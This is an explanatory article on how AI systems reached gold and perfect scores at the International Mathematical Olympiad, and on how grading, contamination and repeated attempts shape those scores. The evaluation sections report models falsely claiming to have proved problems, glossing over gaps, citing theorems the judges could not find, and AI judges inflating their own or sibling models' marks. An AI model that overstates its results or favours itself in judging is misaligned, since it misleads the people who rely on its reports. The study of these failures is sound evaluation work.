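In 2025, Buzzard treated AI's research ability as an open question. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet that year against AI producing a paper good enough for a leading journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

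## How did AI systems reach perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad?

Developers took two routes to top scores at the IMO. On the formal route, a system writes formal proofs, which a computer checks. This route produced the first medal-level score, in 2024. On the natural-language route, a language model writes proofs in ordinary words and symbols, as a contestant does, and people or other models have to judge whether they are correct. This route produced the gold-level scores of 2025 and most of the perfect scores of 2026.

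### Geometry: fixed rules and new points

The formal route first succeeded in geometry, where a fairly small set of rules covers most olympiad problems. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine is a program that applies rules such as "triangles with equal angles are similar" to the known facts about a diagram and adds each new fact to its list. It makes no false deductions, but it can't add a point or line to the diagram, and many olympiad proofs need one. The language model suggests these additions. As the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes, the engine deduces all it can, the model proposes a new point, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram. This repeats until the engine reaches the statement to be proved.

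Very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read. Trinh and colleagues therefore generated millions of theorems and proofs by computer and trained AlphaGeometry's language model on those. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 recent olympiad problems in its test set.

The original AlphaGeometry could express only 66% of the IMO geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 has a richer language for stating problems, which can describe moving points, for example. It also has a faster engine and a stronger language model. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, 2025) reports that it can express 88% of those problems and solves 84% of them, up from 54%.

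The geometry question at the 2024 IMO, Problem 4, shows what the language model contributes. The task is to prove that two angles add up to 180° in a diagram that includes a triangle ABC, the centre I of the circle touching all three sides, and the midpoint L of AB. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI such that AEB is a right angle. This puts E on the circle with diameter AB, so E is as far from L as A and B are, which lets the engine use the fact that L is a midpoint. E also creates several pairs of similar triangles, from which the proof follows. The system took 19 seconds after receiving the problem in its formal language.

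### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof for problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. It writes its proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the method in *Nature* sixteen months after the system's first IMO.

A person writing a Lean proof sees a list of known facts and remaining goals, called the state, and types commands, called tactics, that change it. Suppose the goal is to prove that some prime number is larger than n. A useful tactic introduces a number p, defined as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The remaining goals are to prove that p is prime and that p is larger than n. The second is true because every number from 2 to n divides n!, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1. Lean rejects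 any tactic that does not follow logically from the state, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

This makes proving a theorem like a one-player game, and AlphaProof's design is based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the state as input and outputs a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and mostly explores the branches that look closest to a proof. If a tactic splits the problem into several goals, as in the example above, the proof needs all of them, so the search favours the goal that looks hardest.

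The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. After that, it had to learn from its own attempts at proofs. Unlike a chess program, which can start every game from the same position, a prover needs a large supply of statements to practice on, and people had written few olympiad-style problems in Lean.

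The team therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and repeated rounds of training expanded these into about 70,000 examples. The model then turned roughly one million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many of them were wrong. In a test on 50 typical IMO problems, the model translated 60% correctly, but only a third of those in combinatorics. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, though, so AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving it.

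In the main phase, AlphaProof attempted these statements, and the team trained the network on every proof and disproof that Lean accepted. They discarded the failed attempts. A scheduling program gave priority to statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others, and allowed longer searches on those it had failed to solve. This phase used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) running for twenty days. The translation work used about 100,000 TPU-days.

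The last stage begins only when the system can't solve a problem by searching. Gemini then writes hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem in Lean, including simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous questions. AlphaProof trains on the variants in the same way as before, until it can prove the original. For a problem like the one about the function f from the 2025 IMO, a variant might ask only what f does to prime numbers. Hubert and colleagues say that Pólya's account of human problem solving inspired this method, which closely matches his advice to solve an easier related problem first.

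AlphaProof proved 33.2% of 258 past IMO problems with two minutes of search on one chip, and 43.7% with twelve hours. The extra training on variants, which averaged 500 chip-days per problem, raised this to 58.3%. The system proved more than 70% of the problems in algebra and in number theory, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics. It proved 99.6% of the problems in a corrected version of MiniF2F, the benchmark on which GPT-f had proved 29.2% in 2021.

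### The 2024 contest

At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, though they failed to translate Problem 5, about Turbo the snail, on their first day. The two outside judges, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, had advised that the system's ability to solve the problems mattered more than its ability to translate them. Human contestants, after all, also receive the problems in their own languages. In a side experiment, automatic translation was correct for Problems 1, 2 and 6.

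Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, and a Lean statement has to include the answer. Gemini therefore generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to eliminate the wrong ones with searches of up to ten minutes. It disproved 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

AlphaProof then proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, training on variants of each problem for two to three days. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest of the year, and Gowers described one of the system's constructions as "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4, and the four complete solutions earned 28 points, one short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which were Turbo the snail and Problem 3, the list of counts on which Steve Newman had taken notes. Google DeepMind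 said it also tried a natural-language system on the same problems that year, with promising results.

Other groups have since stopped translating problems into Lean by hand. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that AxiomProver, the start-up Axiom Math's system, takes a problem in ordinary language and writes both the Lean statement and the proof. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight of the twelve Putnam problems by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. The first problem took 110 minutes, and its proof was 652 lines long.

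Automatic translation creates a new risk because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but not that this statement matches the original question. *Magenta* (2026), a system that ties ordinary mathematical reasoning to Lean, added a final judge at the 2026 IMO to address this. If the judge found a serious mismatch between the formal proof and the original problem or argument, the solution counted as incomplete even though Lean had accepted it.

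### From final answers to whole proofs

The natural-language route began with a much simpler reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1. It trained R1 by giving a language model problems with known answers, letting it write out as much working as it liked, and rewarding the attempts that ended in the right answer, without marking the working. A version called R1-Zero, which learned to reason almost entirely in this way, went from about 16% on the 2024 AIME to more than 70%. The AIME problems were equally public before and after this training, so contamination probably doesn't explain most of the gain. Hubert and colleagues credit R1 and OpenAI's earlier model o1 with showing that results keep improving as developers use more computing power, both for this kind of training and for writing out the working.

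Rewarding a model only for its final answer does not teach it to write proofs, because an attempt with a gap in the argument earns as much as a sound one. According to Epoch AI, no model did well at first on the March 2025 USAMO, but the models already had most of the skills they needed, and Epoch AI thought small improvements might be enough for them to do well.

One such improvement was to train on judgments of whole proofs. DeepSeek did this in DeepSeekMath-V2, using a model to write proofs, a verifier to judge them, and a "meta-verifier" to judge the verifier's judgments. NVIDIA later took a similar approach and released nearly everything it used, so its account is a good guide to how the training works. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) made two specialist versions of NVIDIA's general model Nemotron 3 Ultra.

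To make training examples for the first specialist, the team took 15,879 hard problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a DeepSeek model write several proofs of each. Verifiers scored every proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the DeepSeek model revised the failures up to three times. After filtering, 414,890 examples remained. About 126,000 were proofs or revisions, and 236,360, more than half, were judgments of whether a proof was correct.

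The team trained the second specialist with reinforcement learning. They chose 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved in one, two or three of four attempts, which left out problems that were too easy or too hard to learn much from. AlphaProof's scheduling program also left out such problems. The model wrote sixteen proofs of each problem, judge models scored them, and training made the model more likely to write proofs like the higher-scoring ones. The method resembles AlphaProof's main phase, except that language models check the proofs instead of Lean. The team can therefore use any problem without translating it into Lean, but the judges can be wrong, and the model may then learn to write arguments that only look right.

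### Many attempts, checked and revised

The improvement came partly from better training and partly from running models many times and selecting among their attempts. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts can still score full marks if the correct attempt is picked out. In July 2025, the best released model on the new IMO problems was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting the best of its four attempts, it solved the number theory question about f and earned some marks on other problems, but fell well short of gold. Huang and Yang then showed that models that were already public could reach gold level with a scaffold that had a model write a solution, had the solution checked for errors, and sent the errors back for revision. Google's own entry that year, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before settling on an answer.

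NVIDIA's entry for the 2026 IMO shows how such a system works in detail. It used three models, the original Nemotron and the two specialists, and had no access to Lean, other tools or the internet. For each problem, the procedure was as follows:

1. Each model wrote 16 proofs from each of eight different prompts, for a total of 384. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as starting with lemmas or looking for a counterexample.
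2. The two specialists judged every proof eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.
3. If it accepted none, it took up to 16 of the best proofs, attached up to eight critiques to each, and asked all three models to revise them. This produced up to 192 new proofs, which went through the same checks.
4. The system repeated the third step until it accepted a proof or had completed eight rounds.
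5. All three models then marked the finalists on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, with 48 marks for each, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

The team divided the first round between three models because, in their tests, a second model solved problems that the first could not, while doubling a single model's attempts added little.

The entry scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. It solved four problems completely and earned one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The four complete proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of each day's paper, and the other two within 100 minutes. Finding the six proofs took the equivalent of 1,464 hours on one high-end NVIDIA processor, and the full run, including rounds already under way, took about 4,800 hours. AlphaProof had needed two or three days per problem.

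The checking was less reliable than a unanimous vote of 16 might suggest. The system's own verifiers and a separate jury of models both overestimated the entry's score, at about 32 points, and the entire error came from Problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues concluded that the models shared a blind spot. If so, more votes from similar models would not have corrected the error. The team left the system running after the deadline, and it found a better attempt at Problem 6 after more than eight hours. Its own verifiers rejected that attempt, but independent mathematicians unofficially gave it four points out of seven. Problem 3 did not improve.

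### The record from 2024 to 2026

The systems in this table did not all take the same test:

| Year | System | Score | Time or length allowed | Tools | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | No limit; up to three days per problem | Lean and a geometry engine; problems translated by hand | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google) | 35 | 4.5 hours per paper | None: proofs in ordinary language | IMO markers |
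| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 4.5 hours per paper | None | Former IMO medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) and Celia (Huawei) | 42 each | A limit set for AI entries | Not stated | IMO markers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| 2026 | Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 30 | 4.5 hours per paper | None | IMO markers |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | 256,000 tokens per solution | None | Three AI models, with a check by human experts |

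The 2025 results were a clear advance on 2024 because the models read the official problems and wrote their proofs within the contestants' time limit. Both companies' models solved the first five problems completely and missed Problem 6, the tiling problem. Wei said that OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access, and the company presented it as a general reasoning model rather than one built for the IMO. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls this generality the most impressive thing about the result. However, Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that the organisers could not confirm whether people had overseen the calculations.

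In July 2026 two Chinese companies were the first to announce perfect scores. One of them, Xiaohongshu, which runs a social network called RedNote in English, had never entered before. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported that the company's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of a family of three and that the company planned to release it openly. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the organisers gave companies the problems only after the contestants had finished and required solutions within a fixed time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention.

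Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated nine days after the first paper, reports a test of the model shortly before it went on sale. Anthropic gave the model each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous proof, and no scaffold. The model produced four separate solutions to each problem. Three judge models, two of them Anthropic's own, compared the solutions with a marking scheme and accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each seven points. One solution exceeded the length limit, so Anthropic tried again with a lower reasoning setting. The result is strong evidence of reliability compared with most perfect scores in 2026, which came from a single entry or the best of several attempts.

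### What did it cost?

The AFP report also describes a test by the investor Deedy Das, who gave the 2026 problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Das reported 42 for all of them. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* gives a more detailed comparison. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran eight released models on the problems, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 as anonymous markers and a third model to settle disagreements. The number of complete solutions is the number of problems on which a model received all seven points:

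| Model | Score | Complete solutions | Cost of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 6 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 5 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 4 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 3 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 3 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 3 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | 1 | $0.23 |

The perfect score for about three dollars fits with the other evidence, but the gold medal for twelve cents is doubtful. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, while the price covers only the best run. DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved only three problems completely. Those solutions earned 21 points, enough for bronze, and the judge models gave it the other nine points as partial credit. Partial marks are much harder to earn at the IMO itself, where the official markers gave Nemotron one point on each of Problems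 3 and 6, fewer than model judges had given it.

Das and Cline also disagree. Kimi K3 scored 42 in one test and 35 in the other on the same six problems. Cline warns that small changes to the prompt, repeated attempts and problems with the companies hosting the models can shift the scores, and the two tests may have used different marking standards. A single score is therefore only a rough measure of a released model, except perhaps for the strongest ones, which score near 42 in every test.

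### What changed between 2025 and 2026?

The higher scores don't seem to be due to an easier paper. The gold cutoff fell from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, so contestants probably found the 2026 paper harder overall. Seven contestants scored full marks in 2026 and five in 2025, which suggests that the hardest problems were about as hard as before. The 2026 paper may have lacked a problem as hard for AI as the tiling problem, though most of the weaker models still failed to solve Problem 3.

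A better explanation is that the strongest models no longer depended on scaffolds. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five released models on the 2026 problems, with each model run first in its developer's coding program and then in AutoFyn, a scaffold shared by all five. A proof that left an essential step unproved earned no points. AutoFyn raised the average score of the open model GLM 5.2 from 20.7 to 32.0, from bronze level to gold, but added only two points to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems with or without it. The weaker models never solved Problem 3 in eighteen runs, even with AutoFyn. A scaffold can help a model find and repair a proof nearly within its reach, but it can't supply an idea missing from every attempt.

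The models also became more widely available. In 2025, gold-level scores came from unreleased models or from scaffolds around public ones. A year later, anyone could buy access to a model that scored full marks, and NVIDIA had published two specialized models that reached gold level, along with their training data and code. Open models also made it cheaper to train new ones. NVIDIA's team didn't need people to write hundreds of thousands of proofs and judgments, because DeepSeek's model could write them.

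Much less is known about how the systems with perfect scores improved. Anthropic says in its system card that it trained Claude Opus 5 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models, then trained it further to behave as a good assistant. The card gives no details of the mathematical training, such as how many problems the model practised on, whether it was rewarded for final answers or whole proofs, or how much computing power the company used. The news reports on Huawei and Xiaohongshu describe the contest rules but not the training, the number of attempts or the cost. Google and OpenAI disclosed little about their 2025 models beyond the test conditions.

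Developers have disclosed the most about the lower-scoring systems. Google DeepMind published the size of AlphaProof's network, its training steps and its computing time, and NVIDIA released almost everything behind its system that scored 30 points. These disclosures show that reinforcement learning, models that judge proofs, and many attempts in parallel can bring a system to gold level. Only the companies that built the systems that scored 42 know whether they used the same methods with more computing power or something new.

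## What does a competition score tell us about an AI system?

A contestant who scores 42 at the IMO has almost certainly never seen the problems before, has worked alone, and could explain the proofs afterwards. AI systems earn the same score under conditions that vary from test to test. The meaning of their score depends on whether the problems asked for proofs, whether they were in the model's training data, who marked the work, how many attempts the model made, and how hard the exam was.

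### Right answers without proofs

By early 2025 the best reasoning models matched top students on the AIME, where only the final answer counts. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They started within hours of the 2025 USAMO problems' release and eventually tried eleven models four times on each of the six problems. Two judges from a panel of four marked each proof out of seven. All four had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

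The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini averaged 9.1 and 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

An answer-only test would not catch most of the mistakes. Models called essential steps trivial, or checked a pattern for small numbers and asserted it for all numbers. Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one value of an index and then used it for every value. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. In Problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, but put only the number 2 in a box as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed this on training that rewards a single boxed answer.

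The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas a human contestant who is stuck usually knows it. The judges singled out only two attempts, both by o3, in which the model reported that it could not solve the problem.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, which marks only final answers, and about 25% on the USAMO, which requires proofs. The proof requirement doesn't explain the whole drop, because the USAMO problems are also harder. Epoch AI rates even the last two AIME questions as easier than the easiest USAMO problems.

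AI scores on the USAMO rose sharply within a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest and GPT-5.4 scored 95%, while the best score by a model released before the 2025 contest was just under 5%. Petrov and colleagues had counted Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 25%, as available before the 2025 problems became public, but the rise is very large from either starting point.

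Final-answer scores were still a poor guide to proof-writing in 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 82% on a set of final-answer contests and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78%, but on the USAMO, which requires proofs, they scored 95% and 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers, with 86%, but more than twenty points lower on proofs.

False claims of success have become rarer too, at least in the strongest models. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to prove false statements taken from research papers, none of its 168 responses claimed a proof.

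### Problems the model has met before

Contamination can inflate a score. One way to look for it is to write new problems like those in an old test and see whether scores fall, as the GSM1k dataset does for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Another way, used in MATH-Perturb, is to alter the problems in an existing test. *MathArena* notes that evidence has confirmed contamination in GSM8K, but argues that altered problems are only a partial remedy because they rely on the same reasoning as the originals.

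MathArena runs models on each contest as soon as it takes place. Its first study covered more than fifty models and 162 problems from seven competitions.

It also tested for contamination by comparing models with students. A model that matches the top 5% of students on the 2025 AIME should also land near the top 5% on the 2024 paper, even if that paper was easier, because students would have done better on it too. A model that does much better than this on the older paper was probably trained on it. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points above the expected level on the 2024 AIME, and a preview version of QwQ scored about 40 points above it. The discrepancy was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less famous and so less likely to be in training data.

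Even a new contest may contain old problems. A search found online versions of 8 of the 30 questions from the 2025 AIME and 1 of the 30 from HMMT. Most were among the easier questions, so they made little difference to the results.

Contamination did not explain most of what reasoning models could do. GPT-5 averaged 91% over four 2025 final-answer contests, and several models beat the top-1% cutoff for human participants on the 2025 AIME and HMMT. Some of those models came out after the contests, but models released before them also scored high. The IMO is less exposed to contamination than most contests, since its problems are new and AI companies published their 2025 and 2026 results within days or weeks of the exam.

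Wide reading can still help a model even without contamination. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI noticed that language models recognised a link between Problem 3 of the 2025 USAMO and Gabriel graphs, a specialist topic that the organisers probably did not expect any contestant to know. The link wasn't enough to solve the problem. A similar link might be enough in another year, and the model's success would then be better evidence of its knowledge than of its ingenuity.

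### Who marked the proofs?

The IMO keeps its marking schemes confidential, so outsiders can't mark a script exactly as the coordinators would. A few weeks before the 2025 contest, Joseph Myers, who had helped judge AlphaProof's proofs in 2024, said on the Lean community's forum that a fair comparison with people requires marking AI scripts with the same schemes as human scripts. He said AI companies that wanted an independent assessment should therefore have asked the organisers much earlier to let some coordinators mark their scripts after the contestants'. Kevin Buzzard replied that he had emailed the organisers (Myers and Buzzard, 2025).

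One coordinator described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to judge the AI solutions on the spot. The coordinator advised scepticism about any claim that coordinators had verified the results, because such a reading involves no marking scheme, no team leader and no comparison with other scripts. There were also no formal rules for AI entries. Contestants' marks are published even when they are zero, but a company could withhold a poor result. Burnham had worried that Google might announce AlphaProof's 2025 results only if they were impressive.

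The score of 35 points was exactly the gold cutoff in 2025, so if a marker had taken off one point for a gap in any of the five solutions, the result would have been a silver medal.

There is good evidence that the proofs deserved full marks anyway. Both companies published their solutions, so any mathematician could check them. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points, and Popular Science quotes him as saying that the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI chose the former medallists who graded its solutions. But marking schemes matter most for incomplete solutions, and both companies claimed complete solutions to the five problems. The doubts about the grading procedure were fair, but they give little reason to think that the scores were wrong.

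Later tests were better organised. Dekoninck and colleagues describe how official juries marked AI entries to two undergraduate contests in late 2025, the Putnam and Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer competition. The Putnam's markers knew that the scripts came from AI but not from which model, and used the same marking schemes as for the students. The Schweitzer jury didn't know that any of its scripts came from AI. On the Putnam, a DeepSeek model with a scaffold scored 86%, enough to place among the top three human contestants. By the 2026 IMO, Xiaohongshu was referring to the contest's "official judging process", as quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

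Many published scores, however, come from AI judges, which were very inaccurate at first. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking, and compared their marks with the human judges' marks. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, and the human judges gave them 0.9. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was closer to the human marks overall but favoured other OpenAI models. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the human judges.

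For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues used a jury of three models, held a second round of judging if the first marks were far apart, and took the lowest of the three marks. Two of the models still marked their own proofs higher than human reviewers did. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own 86% against the reviewers' 74%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own 59% against 47%. But the combined marks for the three models on the jury were within one percentage point of the human ones. People had first rewritten most of the marking schemes, which helped because small flaws in the wording had caused marking errors. AI marking can evidently work, but a score from a single AI judge, especially one from the same company as the contestant, deserves suspicion.

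### One attempt or thirty-two

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports Terence Tao's remark in July 2025 that what AI can do depends on how you test it. MathArena's tests of public models on the 2025 IMO show how much. For each solution that the human judges saw, the model wrote 32 and chose one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. GPT-5, which came out shortly after the contest, averaged 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13, both short of the 19 needed for bronze. One judge who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the selection. With a different scaffold, which checked and revised its proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached gold level on the same problems.

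The 13 points and the gold both came from the same model. The 13 points are closer to what a user would get from asking it a question, though even that score is too high an estimate, and the gold is closer to what the model can do when someone puts effort into using it. A low score may reflect the test more than the model's ability.

Dekoninck and colleagues list several cases from their own work. On Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, one DeepSeek model's score rose from 25% to 50% when they raised the limit on code runs from 20 to 200 per problem. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash failed easy problems because the instructions included "think step by step", which for some reason made it stop thinking too soon. Both tests were fair in the sense that every model had the same rules, but the scores weren't a good measure of what the models could do.

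### The same ability, a different medal

Burnham's objection to the 2025 gold medals would apply even if every proof was original and correct. In a July 2025 article for Epoch AI, written before the contest, he called medals "a fickle metric" because the gold cutoff depends on human scores, and different problems are hard for people and for machines. He put the chance of gold for a system like AlphaProof at 70%, but thought nearly all of that chance came from problem sets that could be solved by laborious methods, and a gold won that way would show nothing new.

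In his second article, in August, Chen argued that this was more or less what had happened with the language models. He rated the first five problems 25 or below, and AI systems had already solved problems at least that hard. In May, Google had announced that Gemini Deep Think solved a 30-rated problem from that year's USAMO, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The sixth problem, rated 50, was far harder than anything an AI system had solved. The medals therefore showed only that the new models' ability was somewhere between 25 and 50, which was already known.

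Burnham had also given only a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6 or find a creative solution. Both companies' models solved Problem 3, so the forecast was wrong if taken literally, but that problem was unusually easy for its position. Chen's difficulty ratings put no Problem 3 since 2000 below it and only two others level with it.

Medals can mislead by a surprising amount, as a simple calculation shows. Imagine a system that solves every problem Chen rates 30 or below, gets no points on the rest, and never improves. This is a reasonable guess at where the best language models were in mid-2025, because Epoch AI tried the public version of Deep Think ten times on each of two harder problems from 2024, rated 35 and 40, and it failed every time. Chen's table gives the ratings for past papers, and the IMO's *Results* page gives the medal cutoffs:

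| Year | Chen's ratings, Problems 1 to 6 | Score | Cutoffs (gold, silver, bronze) | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10, 20, 25, 5, 20, 25 | 42 | 30, 20, 11 | Gold |
| 2006 | 5, 30, 35, 10, 30, 45 | 28 | 28, 19, 15 | Gold |
| 2017 | 5, 40, 40, 15, 35, 40 | 14 | 25, 19, 16 | None |
| 2022 | 10, 15, 40, 10, 20, 40 | 28 | 34, 29, 23 | Bronze |
| 2023 | 5, 25, 30, 10, 35, 45 | 28 | 32, 25, 18 | Silver |
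| 2024 | 5, 25, 45, 10, 35, 40 | 21 | 29, 22, 16 | Bronze |
| 2025 | 5, 20, 25, 15, 15, 50 | 35 | 35, 28, 19 | Gold |

Over the 26 contests from 2000 to 2025, this unchanging system would have won eight golds, fourteen silvers and three bronzes, and no medal in 2017. It would have scored perfectly in 2001. A score of 28 would have earned gold in 2006, silver in 2023 and bronze in 2022. The system would have won bronze in 2024 and gold in 2025, and anyone who saw only those two results could have mistaken the change for a breakthrough.

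Whether an improvement raises the score also depends on the paper. In 2025, a system that could solve every problem up to difficulty 25 and one that could solve every problem up to difficulty 45 would both have scored 35. In 2017, the same improvement would have tripled the score from 14 to 42. Any limit from 15 to 30 would have given 14 points that year, a limit of 35 would have given 21, and a limit of 40 would have given 42.

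Real systems don't always solve easier problems before harder ones. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem rated 40 but missed Turbo the snail, rated 35, because combinatorics was AlphaProof's weak point. The calculation also leaves out partial credit, and a single extra point would have changed the medal in several years, including 2007, 2014, 2022 and 2024. Chen's ratings also depend partly on the results. Chen solved Problem 1 of 2005 immediately but rated it 20 after seeing how many strong students had missed it. The table is therefore an illustration rather than a reconstruction, but the medal is still a poor measure of progress.

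Epoch AI's August article also says the 2025 medals were evidence that a model could be trusted to get moderately hard work right the first time, which is arguably more useful than solving one harder problem now and then. Each experimental model had only one submission per problem and still produced five proofs without a logical gap, while earlier models often solved a problem on one attempt in four. Ordinary written proofs are a good test of reliability because people agree on what makes a proof valid but, at least in 2025, no program could reliably check one.

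### Cases and algebra instead of ideas

AI systems sometimes get full marks in ways that would surprise the people who set the problem. Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO is about functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y and f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y) is true. The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single such function as r varies.

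Burnham describes the human approach as proving general facts about f and building on them. A natural first fact is that f never gives two inputs the same output. To prove it, first set x = y, which turns both equations into f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). Then suppose that f(a) = f(b), and set x = a and y = b. The left side of the first equation becomes f(a + f(a)), which equals a + f(a), and the right side is f(a) + b, so a = b. In the second equation, the left side equals b + f(b) and the right side is a + f(b), so again a = b. The later steps are similar in kind but harder.

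AlphaProof instead applied the original condition repeatedly, producing a long case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for markers resembles it. Burnham doubted that anyone would want to read AlphaProof's analysis, while Gowers, who marked the proof, was impressed by one of its constructions. Their opinions probably concern different parts of the solution, because the problem requires both an example of a function that reaches the maximum and a proof that no function exceeds it.

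In geometry, language models tend to turn the diagram into coordinates and work through pages of equations. Petrov and colleagues received 44 attempts at the geometry problem on the 2025 USAMO. Nine were correct, and all nine used algebra without any geometric idea that might have shortened the work. Models still did this in 2026, when the algebra ran to so many pages that the human reviewers relied on the AI jury to find the errors and mainly checked that it had penalised them consistently.

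The clearest example is Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, about sunny lines. Chen's solution covers the step from one triangle to the next smaller one in a sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's models spent paragraphs of algebra on it. No public model that MathArena tested before Burnham's article solved the problem, although it was the easiest on the exam for people. Burnham's explanation is that language models lack spatial intuition and need extra working to compensate. Some other readers thought OpenAI's proof took much the same route as most people would, and Google's was less obvious but neater.

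A contest score is meant to indicate a more general ability. When a student solves a hard problem, we infer that the student can find the right idea, and we expect that ability to carry over to problems that routine work can't solve. If a machine checks a thousand cases instead of finding the idea, its score is still genuine, but it is weaker evidence that the machine can solve such problems. Petrov and colleagues made this point about geometry, saying that computation rarely works on harder problems and adds little understanding. Burnham suspected that most mathematicians would regard reasoning like AlphaProof's as a dead end for the problems that interest them.

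The IMO gives seven points for any correct proof, however ugly. People use algebra in geometry too. Chen's scale treats complex numbers and barycentric coordinates, which turn a diagram into equations, as standard techniques for a trained contestant. Students avoid long calculations in the exam mainly because they don't have time, but a computer can do them quickly. Calculating at length may therefore be a sensible method for a solver that makes few slips and doesn't tire, rather than a sign that it lacks insight.

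The objection was strongest against AlphaProof in 2024. It was weaker against the language models of 2025, because four of their five solutions, all but the geometry, contained little that looked alien. The prediction that laborious methods would lead nowhere now looks wrong if it was meant to cover AI in general, since AI systems have proved famous open problems in 2026. The objection is still a fair warning against reading a machine's score as if it were a person's, because the score shows only which problems the system can solve, and we have to read its proofs to see how it solved them.

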